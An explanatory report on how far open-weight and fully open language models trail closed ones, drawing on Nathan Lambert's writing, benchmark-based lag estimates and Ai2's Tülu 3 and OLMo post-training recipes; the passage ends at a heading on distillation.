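# Nathan Lambert and other open-model advocates on the gap between open and closed AI models

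## What open models are and what Lambert argues about them

Some developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, keep their models closed and sell access to them. Others release open models, which anyone can run, and a few also publish the data and code used to produce them. The most capable models have so far been closed, and people who follow the field usually measure in months how far open models trail them. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models and writes about them, is among the best-known advocates of open release. He argues that open models will keep trailing the best closed ones but are still worth building.

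### Closed, open-weight and fully open models

A trained language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. The maker of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and offers the model only through a product or a paid interface, as Anthropic does with Claude. The maker of an open-weight model posts the weights for download, as Alibaba does with Qwen. Fully open models, such as the OLMo models from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), also come with their training data and code.

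Lambert drew roughly these lines in *Open Language Models* (2026), a guest lecture at Harvard, where he also stressed that openness is a spectrum. The chip maker Nvidia, for instance, releases much but not all of the data behind its Nemotron models. Licences also vary. DeepSeek's allows nearly any use, while the Chinese company Moonshot AI requires a separate agreement from larger businesses that sell access to its Kimi K3.

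Training has two broad stages. In pre-training, the developer shows the model trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next one. Feuer's *Post-Training in the Open* (2026) defines post-training broadly as everything after that. This second stage turns a text predictor into a model that follows instructions, reasons and uses tools. One method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the developer trains the model towards the kind they prefer. In a newer method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer and rewards the correct ones. In distillation, the developer trains a model on answers collected from a stronger one, which saves a great deal of work but requires the stronger model to exist already.

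The difference between open-weight and fully open models matters a lot for research, though it hardly matters to most users. Suppose a model scores 90 percent on a set of mathematics problems. It may have learned mathematics, or its training text may have contained those problems with their answers. A researcher who has the training data can search it for the problems, but one who has only the weights has no direct way to check. Percy Liang, a Stanford computer scientist, made this argument in a late 2024 interview, Air Street Press' *Percy Liang on truly open AI*. Liang had co-written a study of 30 major models and found that only nine came with enough information to judge whether their scores meant anything. His example of the danger was GPT-4, which solved older problems from the programming site Codeforces perfectly and scored zero on newer ones.

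Researchers can still do plenty of work with weights alone. Liang credits Meta's Llama models with safety work that might not otherwise have happened, and Lambert's Harvard lecture lists Llama and Qwen among the key models for researchers. But researchers cannot experiment on the training itself with only the weights. When Meta released Llama 2 in 2023, it withheld the code and data for its RLHF stage. Lambert complained that outside researchers therefore could not settle basic questions, such as whether RLHF requires reinforcement learning or could use simpler methods.

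### Lambert's work and his interest in the question

Lambert came to language models from robotics and reinforcement learning, as he recounts in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He finished a doctorate at Berkeley in 2022 and joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, where he wrote a widely read explanation of RLHF after ChatGPT came out. In October 2023 he moved to Ai2. There he organised the Tülu 3 post-training project, whose paper introduced the term RLVR, and co-led OLMo as head of its post-training. He left in June 2026.

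Lambert now runs Trillium Labs, a non-profit for open research on post-training. He also writes Interconnects, a newsletter with about 70,000 subscribers. In August 2025 he started the ATOM Project, a campaign for American open models.

Lambert has a stake in the answer because he builds open models, campaigns for them and needs institutions to pay for them. Since June 2026 he has also been a paid adviser to Arcee AI, which makes open-weight models, and to Mercor, which supplies training data to AI developers. He disclosed both agreements in Interconnects' *State of the blog, mid-2026* (2026) and wrote that he would quit the roles if they kept him from speaking his mind. His forecast that open models will not catch up is awkward for someone who campaigns for them, which is some reason to take it seriously. His claim that public post-training recipes are falling further behind is more convenient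 for him, since it is also the case for funding Trillium Labs.

### How his position developed

In January 2024 many people expected an "open GPT-4" within the year. Lambert (2024) agreed in *Where 2024’s “open GPT4” can’t match OpenAI’s* that an open model would soon reach GPT-4's published test scores, but thought this would be only a first step.

His main reason was post-training. He wrote that open methods for RLHF were "severely lacking their closed counterparts". He called the popular substitute, direct preference optimization, a starting point. It trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, without a separate reward model. Most public fine-tuning data came from GPT-4 or Claude. The people with five years' experience of RLHF worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and doing it well took a team of about five or more people, including strong engineers.

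He also thought the comparison was muddled. ChatGPT is a product that includes other systems around the model, such as one that screens its answers, while an open release is usually just weights. Comparing the two makes the open model look worse than it is, but a user who downloads the weights still does not get what a ChatGPT subscriber gets.

By October 2024 Lambert was writing less about the shortcomings of open models and more about their purpose. In *Why I build open language models*, published on Interconnects, he argued for models that are "truly open" rather than partially open. He said they would spread power more widely and keep research and teaching possible outside large companies. Regulators could examine systems directly instead of relying on access that companies arrange, and organisations could keep their own data. He expected many kinds of closed models to survive alongside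 them. He judged that open RLHF work had been "up to years behind" that of the closed companies.

Lambert overstated one claim in that essay, writing that many of the predicted risks of open models, including disinformation and help with biological weapons, "have been disproven". A reader who broadly agreed with him pointed out that the paper he cited showed only that existing studies could not establish the risks, and that the models had been out for too short a time to know. Lambert used milder wording in a September 2026 reading list, where he described an early paper as finding that text models raised documented risks very marginally.

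Lambert gave his fullest view of raw capability in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (February 2026). He wrote that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk that open models are about to catch up with closed ones, and that he finds this talk overblown each time. He put the lag at about six months and "holding steady", and thought a future lag of six to nine months by far the most likely. He also suspected that the popular composite index of test scores overstated the performance of open models, because public tests are easier to train for than the abilities that closed companies measure privately.

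His explanation was mostly about money. When Turing Post asked him that month whether open models would catch up, he answered, "There's no reason to think open models will." He said Chinese laboratories had comparable talent but much less computing power and less money to buy data. Ai2 had spent millions of dollars on machine-generated training data for OLMo 3, while he estimated that the leading companies spent closer to billions on computing. He said he mostly used closed models himself.

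Lambert noticed that the lag was not growing, even though it should be if resources decide the outcome. He offered two partial explanations. One is that gains from extra computing shrink as the amount grows, so a large advantage in spending produces only a modest advantage in performance. The other is that open developers constantly distil from the best closed models on sale. He expected distillation to matter less as reinforcement learning became the main training method, because a model then learns more from its own attempts at tasks than from copying another model.

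Two months later he published a list of predictions, Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026). It opens with his surprise that the top closed models had not pulled away, despite their developers' greater computing power. He still expected American closed companies to "clearly draw ahead". His new argument was that closed companies run popular coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, see how people use them for real work, and could train directly on that feedback. A laboratory that releases weights for others to run gets much less of this feedback.

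Lambert also expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to run into funding trouble, possibly before the end of 2026. He thought the effect on their models would be visible three to nine months later, so this prediction would mostly be tested in 2027. He expected open models to take a growing share of repetitive business automation, where a cheap model that does one job reliably is enough, while closed models kept the work in which people frequently bring new problems.

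By 2026 Lambert still held, as he had in January 2024, that test scores make open models look closer to closed ones than they are, and that the real difference is in post-training. In 2024 he thought the obstacle for open models was a lack of know-how and preference data, which a few good public releases might have fixed. By 2026 he thought it was the cost of computing and of tasks for models to practise on, along with access to users. Publishing a method does not supply computing power, tasks or users.

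Lambert also changed his forecast between February, when he thought the lag would most likely hold steady, and April, when he thought it would most likely widen. No new measurement in between showed the lag growing. The April forecast therefore rests on his reasoning about training and money, and it goes against a record that he called surprising.

He also judges fully open models separately, and more harshly. When he left Ai2 in June 2026, he wrote that fully open post-training recipes were "about as far behind as they ever have been & falling further behind". The lag can hold steady for Qwen or Kimi while growing for OLMo, and much of the confusion about what Lambert believes comes from conflating the two lags.

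### Why others want open models

In the Harvard lecture, Lambert listed four motives for supporting open models: business interest, scientific progress, fear of concentrated power, and freedom in the older, free-software sense that users should control their own computing. He placed himself in the science group with Yann LeCun, long Meta's best-known AI scientist. The motives overlap in practice, but how good an open model has to be depends on the motive.

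Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made the best-known business case for open models in a July 2024 public letter titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. Lambert (2026), in *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, recommends the letter as one of the clearest accounts of why Meta released its models. Lambert's own, less flattering explanation is that Meta earns its money from advertising, so giving models away costs it little in lost sales and weakens rivals that depend on selling access.

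Zuckerberg expected the gap to close and wrote that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry from the following year, but they did not. Lambert noted that by February 2026 the open models people talked about all came from China. He had warned in October 2024 that Meta might stop releasing models at any time, and by 2026 he thought very few businesses had a real monetary reason to build open ones. Nvidia is one exception, because having many model builders keeps it from depending on a few large customers who might design their own chips.

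Open models do less to address the fear of concentrated power if they permanently lag behind closed ones. Lambert concedes that the most powerful models will have the largest effect on daily life and on the world's power structures. If so, an open model six months behind gives governments and companies a useful second supplier, but it does not take the lead away from whoever holds it. The lag is less of a problem for science, because researchers need only a model close enough to current practice that their findings carry over, and a way to see how it was made. Lambert bases most of his case on this scientific use. In February 2026 he said open models would matter most in basic research and in the slow spread of the technology around the world, over decades rather than product cycles.

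Liang shares the scientific motive and is more hopeful about open models' chances against closed ones. In the 2024 interview he cited the success of Linux against Microsoft and Wikipedia against Britannica as reasons to think open development can win, though he did not say when it might or estimate how far open models lag. He also has a commercial interest as a co-founder of Together AI, which sells cloud services for building on open models.

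His main project is Marin, which he created to develop models in public from the first experiment on. Kilaru and Hall (2025), in *Stanford's Marin foundation model*, describe it as an "open lab" that aims to share the code, the data and the development process as well as the model. Outsiders can see the choices that failed, which even a fully open release normally leaves out. The project also tests how few people such work requires. On most days one person kept its 32-billion-parameter model training, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025).

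Marin joined the non-profit Open Athena in 2025 and grew from one full-time employee to ten within about a year, as Hall (2026) reports in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*. In August 2026 the team began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens. The foundation of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife Lori donated the computing time. Anyone could watch the run live. The team scheduled pre-training to end on 1 December, and before it ended they published a prediction of the model's score on a standard test.

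Post-training has been harder. Ben Feuer, who works on it at Marin, reports that public tools for reinforcement learning are immature and that very little good training data for it is available. Other young companies buy such data privately. Feuer estimates that Snowball, the model Marin released in October 2026, is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size, which trail the closed ones.

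## How many months behind: the evidence from test scores

Lambert's six-month figure, like most estimates of the lag, comes from converting test scores into time. The result depends on which tests an analyst uses and which closed model the count starts from. Depending on those choices, open models in 2026 appeared to be anywhere from two to nine months behind.

### How to turn scores into months

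An analyst plots the best score that any publicly available closed model had reached at each date. The line stays flat until a closed model sets a new record. The analyst then takes an open model's score and finds the date when closed models first reached it. The lag is the time between that date and the release of the open model's weights.

An open model's score usually falls between two successive record scores by closed models. Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, measures the lag from the lower record, which the open model has just surpassed. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it from the higher record, set by the first closed model to score at least as well as the open one. The lower record is always older, so Lambert's rule gives a longer lag.

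The estimated gap for Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on 1 December 2026, depends on which closed model the count starts from. Lambert put Ergo at about 38 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the best-known composite index, and said it was six months behind and had just passed GPT-5.5. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April (*Introducing GPT‑5.5*, 2026), 222 days, or 7.3 months, before Ergo. Raschka counted from Claude Fable 5, the first closed model to match Ergo, and got 175 days, or 5.8 months. Lambert's six months therefore fits Raschka's rule better than his own. Closed models passed Ergo's level somewhere between those two releases, so "six to seven months" is a fair reading.

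The result also depends on the day of measurement, because the lag grows daily until a better open model comes out. By Raschka's count, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind by 3 December. Moonshot had been selling access to it since 23 October, and counting from that date would cut the initial lag to 52 days.

### The estimates of 2026

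A staircase needs a scale that stays the same for years, but the Intelligence Index changes because its makers replace tests as models master them. In October 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a separate Progress Index to track models on one continuous scale. Raschka used the Progress Index, and Lambert suggests either that or the Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI. He ranks the Capabilities Index a distant second in prominence to the Intelligence Index.

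Two other estimates came out over the summer. In *Prediction*, Dborin (2026), a founder of the AI company Doubleword, used the Intelligence Index and 18 separate tests. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the tests themselves for the research firm SemiAnalysis.

| Date in 2026 | Source | What was counted | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Lambert | His general reading of scores over time | About 6 months, with 6 to 9 expected |
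| June | Dborin | Average over 18 tests | Just under 5 months |
| August | Cloutier and colleagues | Time for an open model to match an early closed leader in agent work | 4.8 to 6 months |
| December | Lambert | Scores over time, "depending how you measure" | 4 to 6 months for Chinese models, 8 to 9 for American ones |
| December | Raschka | First closed model to match, on the day of open release | 2.1 months for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 5.8 for Ergo |

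Most of these figures are around five or six months. Kimi's two months is the outlier, partly because Raschka measures open models on release day, when the gap is smallest. An average over the whole year would include the weeks between open releases. His figures show no steady trend: the gap was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025 and 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026.

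Cloutier and colleagues make the most developed case that open models are catching up. They argue that no single set of tests can cover the whole history, because developers master each set and move on. So they split the history into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools). For each era, they picked about four tests that people cared about at the time, scaled the scores so that the best result was 100, and averaged them. They then measured how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each era.

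In the first era, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and open models did not close that gap until July 2024. In the reasoning era, catching up took 8.5 months. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, passed GPT-5.2 after six months. The SemiAnalysis team concludes that the time open models take to catch up halves with each era and calls the trend "remarkably consistent".

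Three data points are weak evidence for that conclusion. The catch-up time halves only if Opus 4.5 is the agent era's starting model. If the starting model is GPT-5.2, which scored higher on the same tests, the time falls from 8.5 months to six, or about 30 percent. The method also measures how fast open models reach the level where closed models started an era. Closed models have improved by then, so catch-up times can shrink while the distance to the current leader stays the same.

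Two careful methods give lags for DeepSeek-R1 that differ by about a factor of two. Raschka's figure of 130 days counts from 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. On his scale, R1 matched o1-preview in a little over four months. On the SemiAnalysis tests, R1 still fell 12.1 points short, and only an updated version in May 2025 closed the gap.

Dborin's exercise was a warning about this. He drew a straight line through the lag on the Intelligence Index, which had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line reached zero around 3 December 2026. When he repeated the calculation on the 18 tests, the average lag was almost flat for the entire period. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most other tests it had grown moderately.

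Open models had not caught up by the headline date. On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the Progress Index with 368, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 337. Dborin had doubted his own extrapolation, and his flat average was a much better forecast.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the change of tests

In late April 2026, the best open-weight models were six points behind GPT-5.5 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-October the gap had grown to 12 points. On 23 October, Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro, a version of its three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 with more post-training. Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026) that the new model scored above OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the index and that Moonshot had promised to release the weights on 4 November.

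Artificial Analysis' model page, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, gave the model a score of 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index, 11 points above Kimi K3, and ranked it fourth out of 215 models. 新智元's Chinese news article, *刚刚，Kimi K3.1 Pro杀进全球前四，Agent第一！*, reported the testers' judgement that the release would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to three.

Four days after the launch, Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. Kimi, which had not changed since the launch, scored 46 and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58, so the gap was 12 points again. Lambert counted eight closed models ahead of Kimi on the new chart.

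The gap was even wider counting only models available for download that day. The best of those scored 32, which was 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, a closed model that scored 36.

The new index gives a quarter of its weight to each of four areas:

| Area | Tests and their share of the index |
|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase, long office projects (15%); AutomationBench-AA (5%); GDP.pdf, questions on long documents (5%) |
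| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0, changes to real software projects (15%); Terminal-Bench 4.0, tasks done through a command line (10%) |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science, research tasks done through a command line (15%); CritPt v2 hard subset, research-level physics (10%) |
| General | AA-Omniscience v1.1, factual knowledge (10%) and avoiding made-up answers (5%); HLE-Diamond, expert questions (10%) |

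Artificial Analysis added FrontierCode and Terminal-Bench-Science to the index, revised three of the older tests and dropped three others. Tests with private questions or answers now make up 60 percent of the index, a majority for the first time. This shift began in September, when Artificial Analysis (2026) gave more weight to hidden test sets "to prevent gaming" and removed a science test that models had mastered.

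Three tests account for most of Kimi's new deficit. It scored 37 percent on HLE-Diamond against 68 for Opus 5.5, 34 on Terminal-Bench-Science against 59, and 45 on the physics problems against 61. If the index is a plain weighted average, those differences add up to a little over eight of the 12 points. Kimi scored 67 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, the highest of any model, open or closed.

At least some of Kimi's drop probably comes from version 5 testing subjects it was never good at. Version 5 changed the subject matter at the same time as it introduced private tests, and Kimi's weak results are mostly in science. One of its worst was on Terminal-Bench-Science, even though outside developers can run that test themselves. Part of the drop may also come from Moonshot having trained Kimi to the old tests.

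In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Lambert (2026) thought that the old index had overrated open-weight models and that the new chart exaggerated their decline. In his view, version 5 measures where the best closed models are heading, which is a defensible choice but could miss the routine work that open models do for businesses. He also had doubts about private tests, because outsiders often find mistakes in public tests but cannot check private ones. He expected the leading open developers to make large gains on version 5 within two or three months, with models such as GLM 6 or Kimi 3.5. If they do, the 12-point gap will have reflected what developers had practised for more than what they are able to build.

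### Why Lambert distrusts a single number

Lambert's first complaint is that developers train to the test. A developer who knows the form of a test can build practice tasks that resemble it, and the score then rises faster than the model's general ability. Lambert thinks the best open developers do this a little and the worst do it a lot, since they benefit from appearing to be right behind the leaders. Having the test questions makes it easier, but he adds that developers can also prepare for a hidden test once they know its general form.

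The best evidence for his suspicion comes from Amazon (2026), which published Ergo's results on two kinds of software work. On DeepSWE, a coding test that outsiders can run, the open models had a small lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored about 71. On tasks that Amazon drew from its own businesses and kept out of training, the open models trailed by 15 to 27 points, with Ergo at 65.4 and Kimi at 58.6, compared with 85.3 for Opus 5.5 and 80.8 for GPT-6 Astra.

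This is a cleaner comparison than the change of index, because both tests involve software. It is still one company's private test, and using Amazon's own tasks probably helps Ergo against Kimi, though it is harder to see how that would help the closed models. Both open models also beat GPT-5.5, which scored 55.3. So even on hidden tasks they had passed the level closed models had reached in April 2026, and by Lambert's own rule Ergo was at most 7.3 months behind. Training to the test seems to hide a large difference in quality, but the estimated lag of about half a year does not seem badly wrong.

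His second complaint is that open models are less robust, meaning they cope worse with unfamiliar work. In *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026), he pointed to two tests on which they were very far behind: WeirdML, which sets unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC AGI 2, a set of abstract puzzles. In his own use, open models also handled long conversations less well, and he had to restart them with a fresh context more often than Claude or Codex. But he conceded that open models do unexpectedly well on countless obscure tests, and he did not regard them as a different class of model.

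Florian Brand, Lambert's podcast co-host, offered a related explanation for Kimi's mixed reception. He suspected that Moonshot's training had rewarded reaching a stated goal more than exploring. Most tests in the old index were fairly short and had a stated goal, while ProgramBench, on which Kimi looked weaker, takes much longer and requires the model to explore to work out what to do. Brand also helped the SemiAnalysis team choose its tests, so he is hardly hostile to the argument that open models are catching up.

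Lambert's third complaint is that an average hides how much the gap varies between kinds of work. He expects open models to stay close in coding, where developers can train models on huge amounts of public code and check the answers with a program. He is less confident about office work such as accounting, law and healthcare, where the data are more private. Amazon's figures show the gap also varies between coding and science. Ergo beat the leading closed models on DeepSWE, a coding test, but scored 21.3 on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 67.9 for GPT-6 Astra.

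There is less evidence on office work, and not all of it supports Lambert. On AutomationBench-AA, which Artificial Analysis classifies as knowledge work, Kimi scored 73.3 and Ergo 70, slightly ahead of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. That fits Lambert's bet on open models for repetitive automation, but it means his pessimism about office work is too broad.

At Ai2, Lambert responded to the problem by arguing against averaging the tests when presenting OLMo's results. That is sensible for a researcher choosing a model, but it gives no single figure for how far open models lag behind closed ones, and he still quotes one.

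### Differences that users notice

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, was gloomier. In March 2026, in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control*, he said he regularly tried Chinese open-weight models and felt that the gap had widened. He thought American models were "profoundly ahead" as coding agents, and that test scores didn't show this because developers focus on scoring well. He thought models could differ less in simpler uses, such as looking things up.

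Ball expected closed companies' advantages in computing, data and talent to compound over the next five years. A month after writing that the gap was holding steady, Lambert agreed "a hundred percent" that it would widen in the near future. When he asked Ball why the lead was not already larger, given the difference in spending, Ball said he went back and forth on it.

Nine months later the lag had not visibly grown. Lambert's December range for Chinese models, four to six months, is if anything shorter than his figure for February. Ball may still be right about what he noticed, because if closed models are improving faster than before, a six-month lag covers more progress than it used to, and users would feel a bigger difference even with the same lag.

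The SemiAnalysis team, which argues the opposite case, reports a similar experience. Kimi K3 scored at least as well as Claude Fable 5 on its tests, but the staff still preferred Fable for daily work. They attribute this partly to better tools around the model and partly to the limits of testing. The mismatch also occurs among closed models. GPT-5.2 outscored Claude Opus 4.5 on the same tests, yet users found Claude the more reliable agent. Lambert makes the same point about Google's Gemini 3, which had superb scores but was little used for agent work. These preferences are informal evidence, and people who pay for a closed model may be inclined to like it, but both sides of the argument report them.

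Price also affects the comparison. Developers let users choose how long a model works on a problem, and the published comparisons mostly use the highest setting. On version 5 of the Intelligence Index, Opus 5.5 scored 58 at its highest setting and cost $10.04 per task. At its lowest setting, it cost $0.98 and scored 35, well below Kimi's 46. A business with a fixed budget could therefore face a much smaller gap than the chart shows, or none.

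None of these calculations include the closed companies' unreleased models. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and they estimate a delay of 114 days for Claude Fable 5. Adding 114 days would nearly triple Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release, to about six months, minus however long Moonshot held back its own model.

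## What OLMo and Tülu show about how far open recipes lag, and why

Anyone with enough computing power can retrain a fully open model from scratch, so its score reflects what can be achieved with public knowledge. Kimi's scores also depend on Moonshot's methods, which are partly secret.

Open-weight models trail closed ones by about half a year. Fully open models in turn trail open-weight ones, but few people have tried to estimate by how much. The best evidence on fully open models comes from Ai2, which published Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 in enough detail for others to rebuild them.

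### The Tülu 3 recipe

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) set out to beat Meta's own post-training of Llama 3.1. They started from the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions that Meta had only pre-trained, and later added the 405-billion-parameter version. Meta did not release its pre-training data, so Tülu 3 is evidence only about post-training. Public knowledge of post-training was poor at the time, and none of the top 50 models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers, had publicly available post-training data.

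The team gathered prompts from public datasets and had OpenAI's GPT-4o write more. To vary these, they asked for problems suited to about 250,000 invented characters, such as a machine-learning researcher. They then searched the prompts for leaked test questions, counting a question as leaked if eight-token runs shared with a single training example covered more than half of it. Under this rule, they removed 11.3 percent of one public mathematics dataset. Nobody outside Moonshot can run the same check on Kimi.

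Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learned to imitate example answers to about 939,000 prompts. People wrote some of the answers, GPT-4o wrote many others, including step-by-step mathematics solutions, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote Python programs.

Preference training came next. Four models answered each prompt, and GPT-4o graded every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. The team chose the answer with the highest average as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the rest. They trained the model on these pairs with a form of direct preference optimization. This method measures how much more likely the model has become to write each answer since preference training began, adjusts for the answer's length, and widens the difference in that measure between the preferred answer and the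 rejected one.

This step also bears on whether learning from preferences requires reinforcement learning, a question Lambert had complained after Llama 2 that outsiders could not settle. In an early comparison, the best reinforcement learning run averaged 55.5 and the best direct run 57.3. The result favours the simpler direct method but doesn't rule out reinforcement learning, because the team tried only two reinforcement learning settings and six direct ones.

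The last step was RLVR, in which a program checks the model's answers. For example, given the question "A shop sells three pens for $2. How much do 12 pens cost?", the model writes some working and a final answer. The program compares that answer with the stored one, 8, and gives a fixed reward, say 1, if they match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the model gets this question right a quarter of the time. Its expected reward is 0.25, so a right answer beats expectations by 0.75 and a wrong one falls short by 0.25. In simplified form, the training program then changes the weights by

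$$\Delta\theta \propto (r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here *r* is the reward, *b* is the expected reward, and the last term is the direction to move the weights θ to make answer *y* to question *x* more likely. The update makes right answers more likely and wrong ones less likely. In a toy model where a single number sets the chance of a right answer, one full-sized step based on one right and three wrong attempts raises the success rate from 25 to about 29 percent. Real training takes much smaller steps over many questions, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The program doesn't check the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound solution.

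RLVR added little to Tülu 3's overall score. The 8-billion-parameter model averaged 60.6 after supervised training, 64.7 after preference training and 65.1 after RLVR. The gains were larger in mathematics, where the 405-billion-parameter model rose from 59.9 to 67.3 on MATH, a set of competition problems. The training questions came from the same collection as that test, which probably helped.

| Tülu 3 size | Tülu 3 average | Llama 3.1, Meta's version | Qwen 2.5 of similar size | Closed models |
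|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 65.1 | 62.9 | 66.5 | GPT-3.5 Turbo 64.7 |
| 70 billion | 76.2 | 74.1 | 72.8 | GPT-4o mini 69.6, Claude 3.5 Haiku 75.3 |
| 405 billion | 80.7 | 79.0 | none | GPT-4o 81.6 |

Tülu 3 beat Meta's post-training at all three sizes, which was the goal. Its lead over the larger Qwen comes almost entirely from a reading test called DROP, on which Qwen scored 34.2 and Tülu 74.3. Without DROP, the averages are 76.4 for Tülu and 76.3 for Qwen, and Lambert and colleagues note that many of the lowest scores came from answers in the wrong format. The 70-billion model's lead over Claude 3.5 Haiku is also too small to mean much, partly because the team estimated one of Haiku's scores statistically. Even so, a public recipe had matched a closed model about a month old, although Haiku was Anthropic's small, cheap model and not its best.

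At the smallest size, Tülu scored 43.7 on MATH, far behind Qwen's 69.9. Much of that gap came from pre-training, so a better post-training recipe alone would not have closed it. When the team trained both pre-trained models on the same supervised examples, Qwen scored 49.4 and Llama scored 31.5.

### From OLMo 2 to Olmo 3

Ai2 also pre-trains its own models. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters, trained on up to 6 trillion tokens. Ai2 released the data, training and testing code, logs and intermediate weights. It called the models competitive with Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Google's Gemma 2 models of similar size.

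Olmo 3 followed in November 2025 in two sizes, 7 and 32 billion parameters. Ai2 again published every stage, including the data, and added a "thinking" version that reasons at length before it answers. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the 32-billion version was the strongest fully open thinking model and narrowed but did not close the gap to Qwen 3 32B on reasoning tests, after training on a sixth as many tokens.

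A rough measure of the lag is the number of months between the release of a fully open model and that of the similarly sized open-weight model it matched or nearly matched. If the fully open model was still behind, this number is a minimum. For Olmo 3, Lambert's Interconnects posts about the two releases are dated 28 April and 20 November 2025, 206 days apart.

| Fully open model | Open-weight comparison | Result | Lag in months |
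|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, November 2024 to March 2025 | Qwen 2.5, September 2024 | Competitive, according to Ai2 | About 2 to 6 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B, November 2025 | Qwen 3 32B, April 2025 | Still behind | More than 6.8 |
| Marin's Snowball, October 2026 | Best models of similar size | Behind, by Feuer's estimate | 9 to 15 |

Developers have long since released better models than any in the Ai2 rows. The trend fits Lambert's view that fully open models are falling further behind, but it rests on three releases from two organisations, and each developer evaluated its own model.

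The lag behind closed models is longer. Olmo 3 Think came out 14 months after OpenAI's o1-preview and ten months after DeepSeek-R1. These gaps are between release dates, regardless of how the models scored. Adding Ai2's score-based lag behind open-weight models to those models' lag behind closed ones would underestimate the total, because Ai2 compares its models with others of the same size, and the best open-weight models are far larger.

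### Ai2 since Olmo 3

No headline in Ai2's *Newsletter archive* from April to November 2026 names a successor to Olmo 3. The headlines feature an open web agent, models for robots and motion, and joint work on climate modelling. The October headline mentions two open releases without naming them. But work on the Olmo software continued. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) covers training mixture-of-experts models, in which only part of the network processes each token. DeepSeek and Moonshot had used that design for years.

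Lambert wrote on Interconnects that he never managed to start another big post-training project at Ai2 after Olmo 3, though he praised colleagues' work in the spring of 2026. He said Ai2's models were obviously far from the best in performance, even among models of their size. He thought they were valuable because they gave researchers a complete recipe for studying specific questions, and he was pleased to find many graduate students building on Olmo.

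Fully open models do not trail in every field. Ai2 (2026) reported that MolmoAct 2, its open model for controlling robots, outperformed leading proprietary models on standard robotics tests. Most robotics teams publish too little for others to reproduce their work.

### Computing power and staff

In 2024 the final post-training runs took little compute. For Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, the supervised and preference stages took about 270 GPU-hours on Nvidia H100 chips. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 4,400. Those amounts are within reach of a university, though they leave out RLVR and all the trial runs.

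Post-training has since become much heavier. In *My recent talks on the state of post-training & open models*, Lambert (2026) said it had gone in 18 months from a fairly light process to the main source of progress in leading models. Tülu 3 used reinforcement learning as a finishing step, while Zhipu's GLM-5, as Interconnects summarised it, went through three rounds of reinforcement learning, for reasoning, agent work and general skills. Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 went through three specialist rounds, a merging step and a final round.

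Computing power also limits pre-training. Olmo 3 was trained on about a sixth as many tokens as Qwen 3, which means roughly a sixth of the computing for models of equal size, so it came quite close to Qwen 3 for the computing Ai2 used. *Molmo2* (2026) attributes the lag of Ai2's video model behind the best open-weight models to limited computing and a lack of public training data containing long videos.

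Some of the delay had less to do with resources. Ai2 had published RLVR two months before DeepSeek released R1, yet Lambert admits the team was "too slow to react to reasoning models". The team had planned to release Olmo 3 in June or July 2025, within about three months of Qwen 3, but took extra time and trained a bigger model. A small organisation can run only a few large projects at once, and one slow decision can add months to its lag.

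### Distillation

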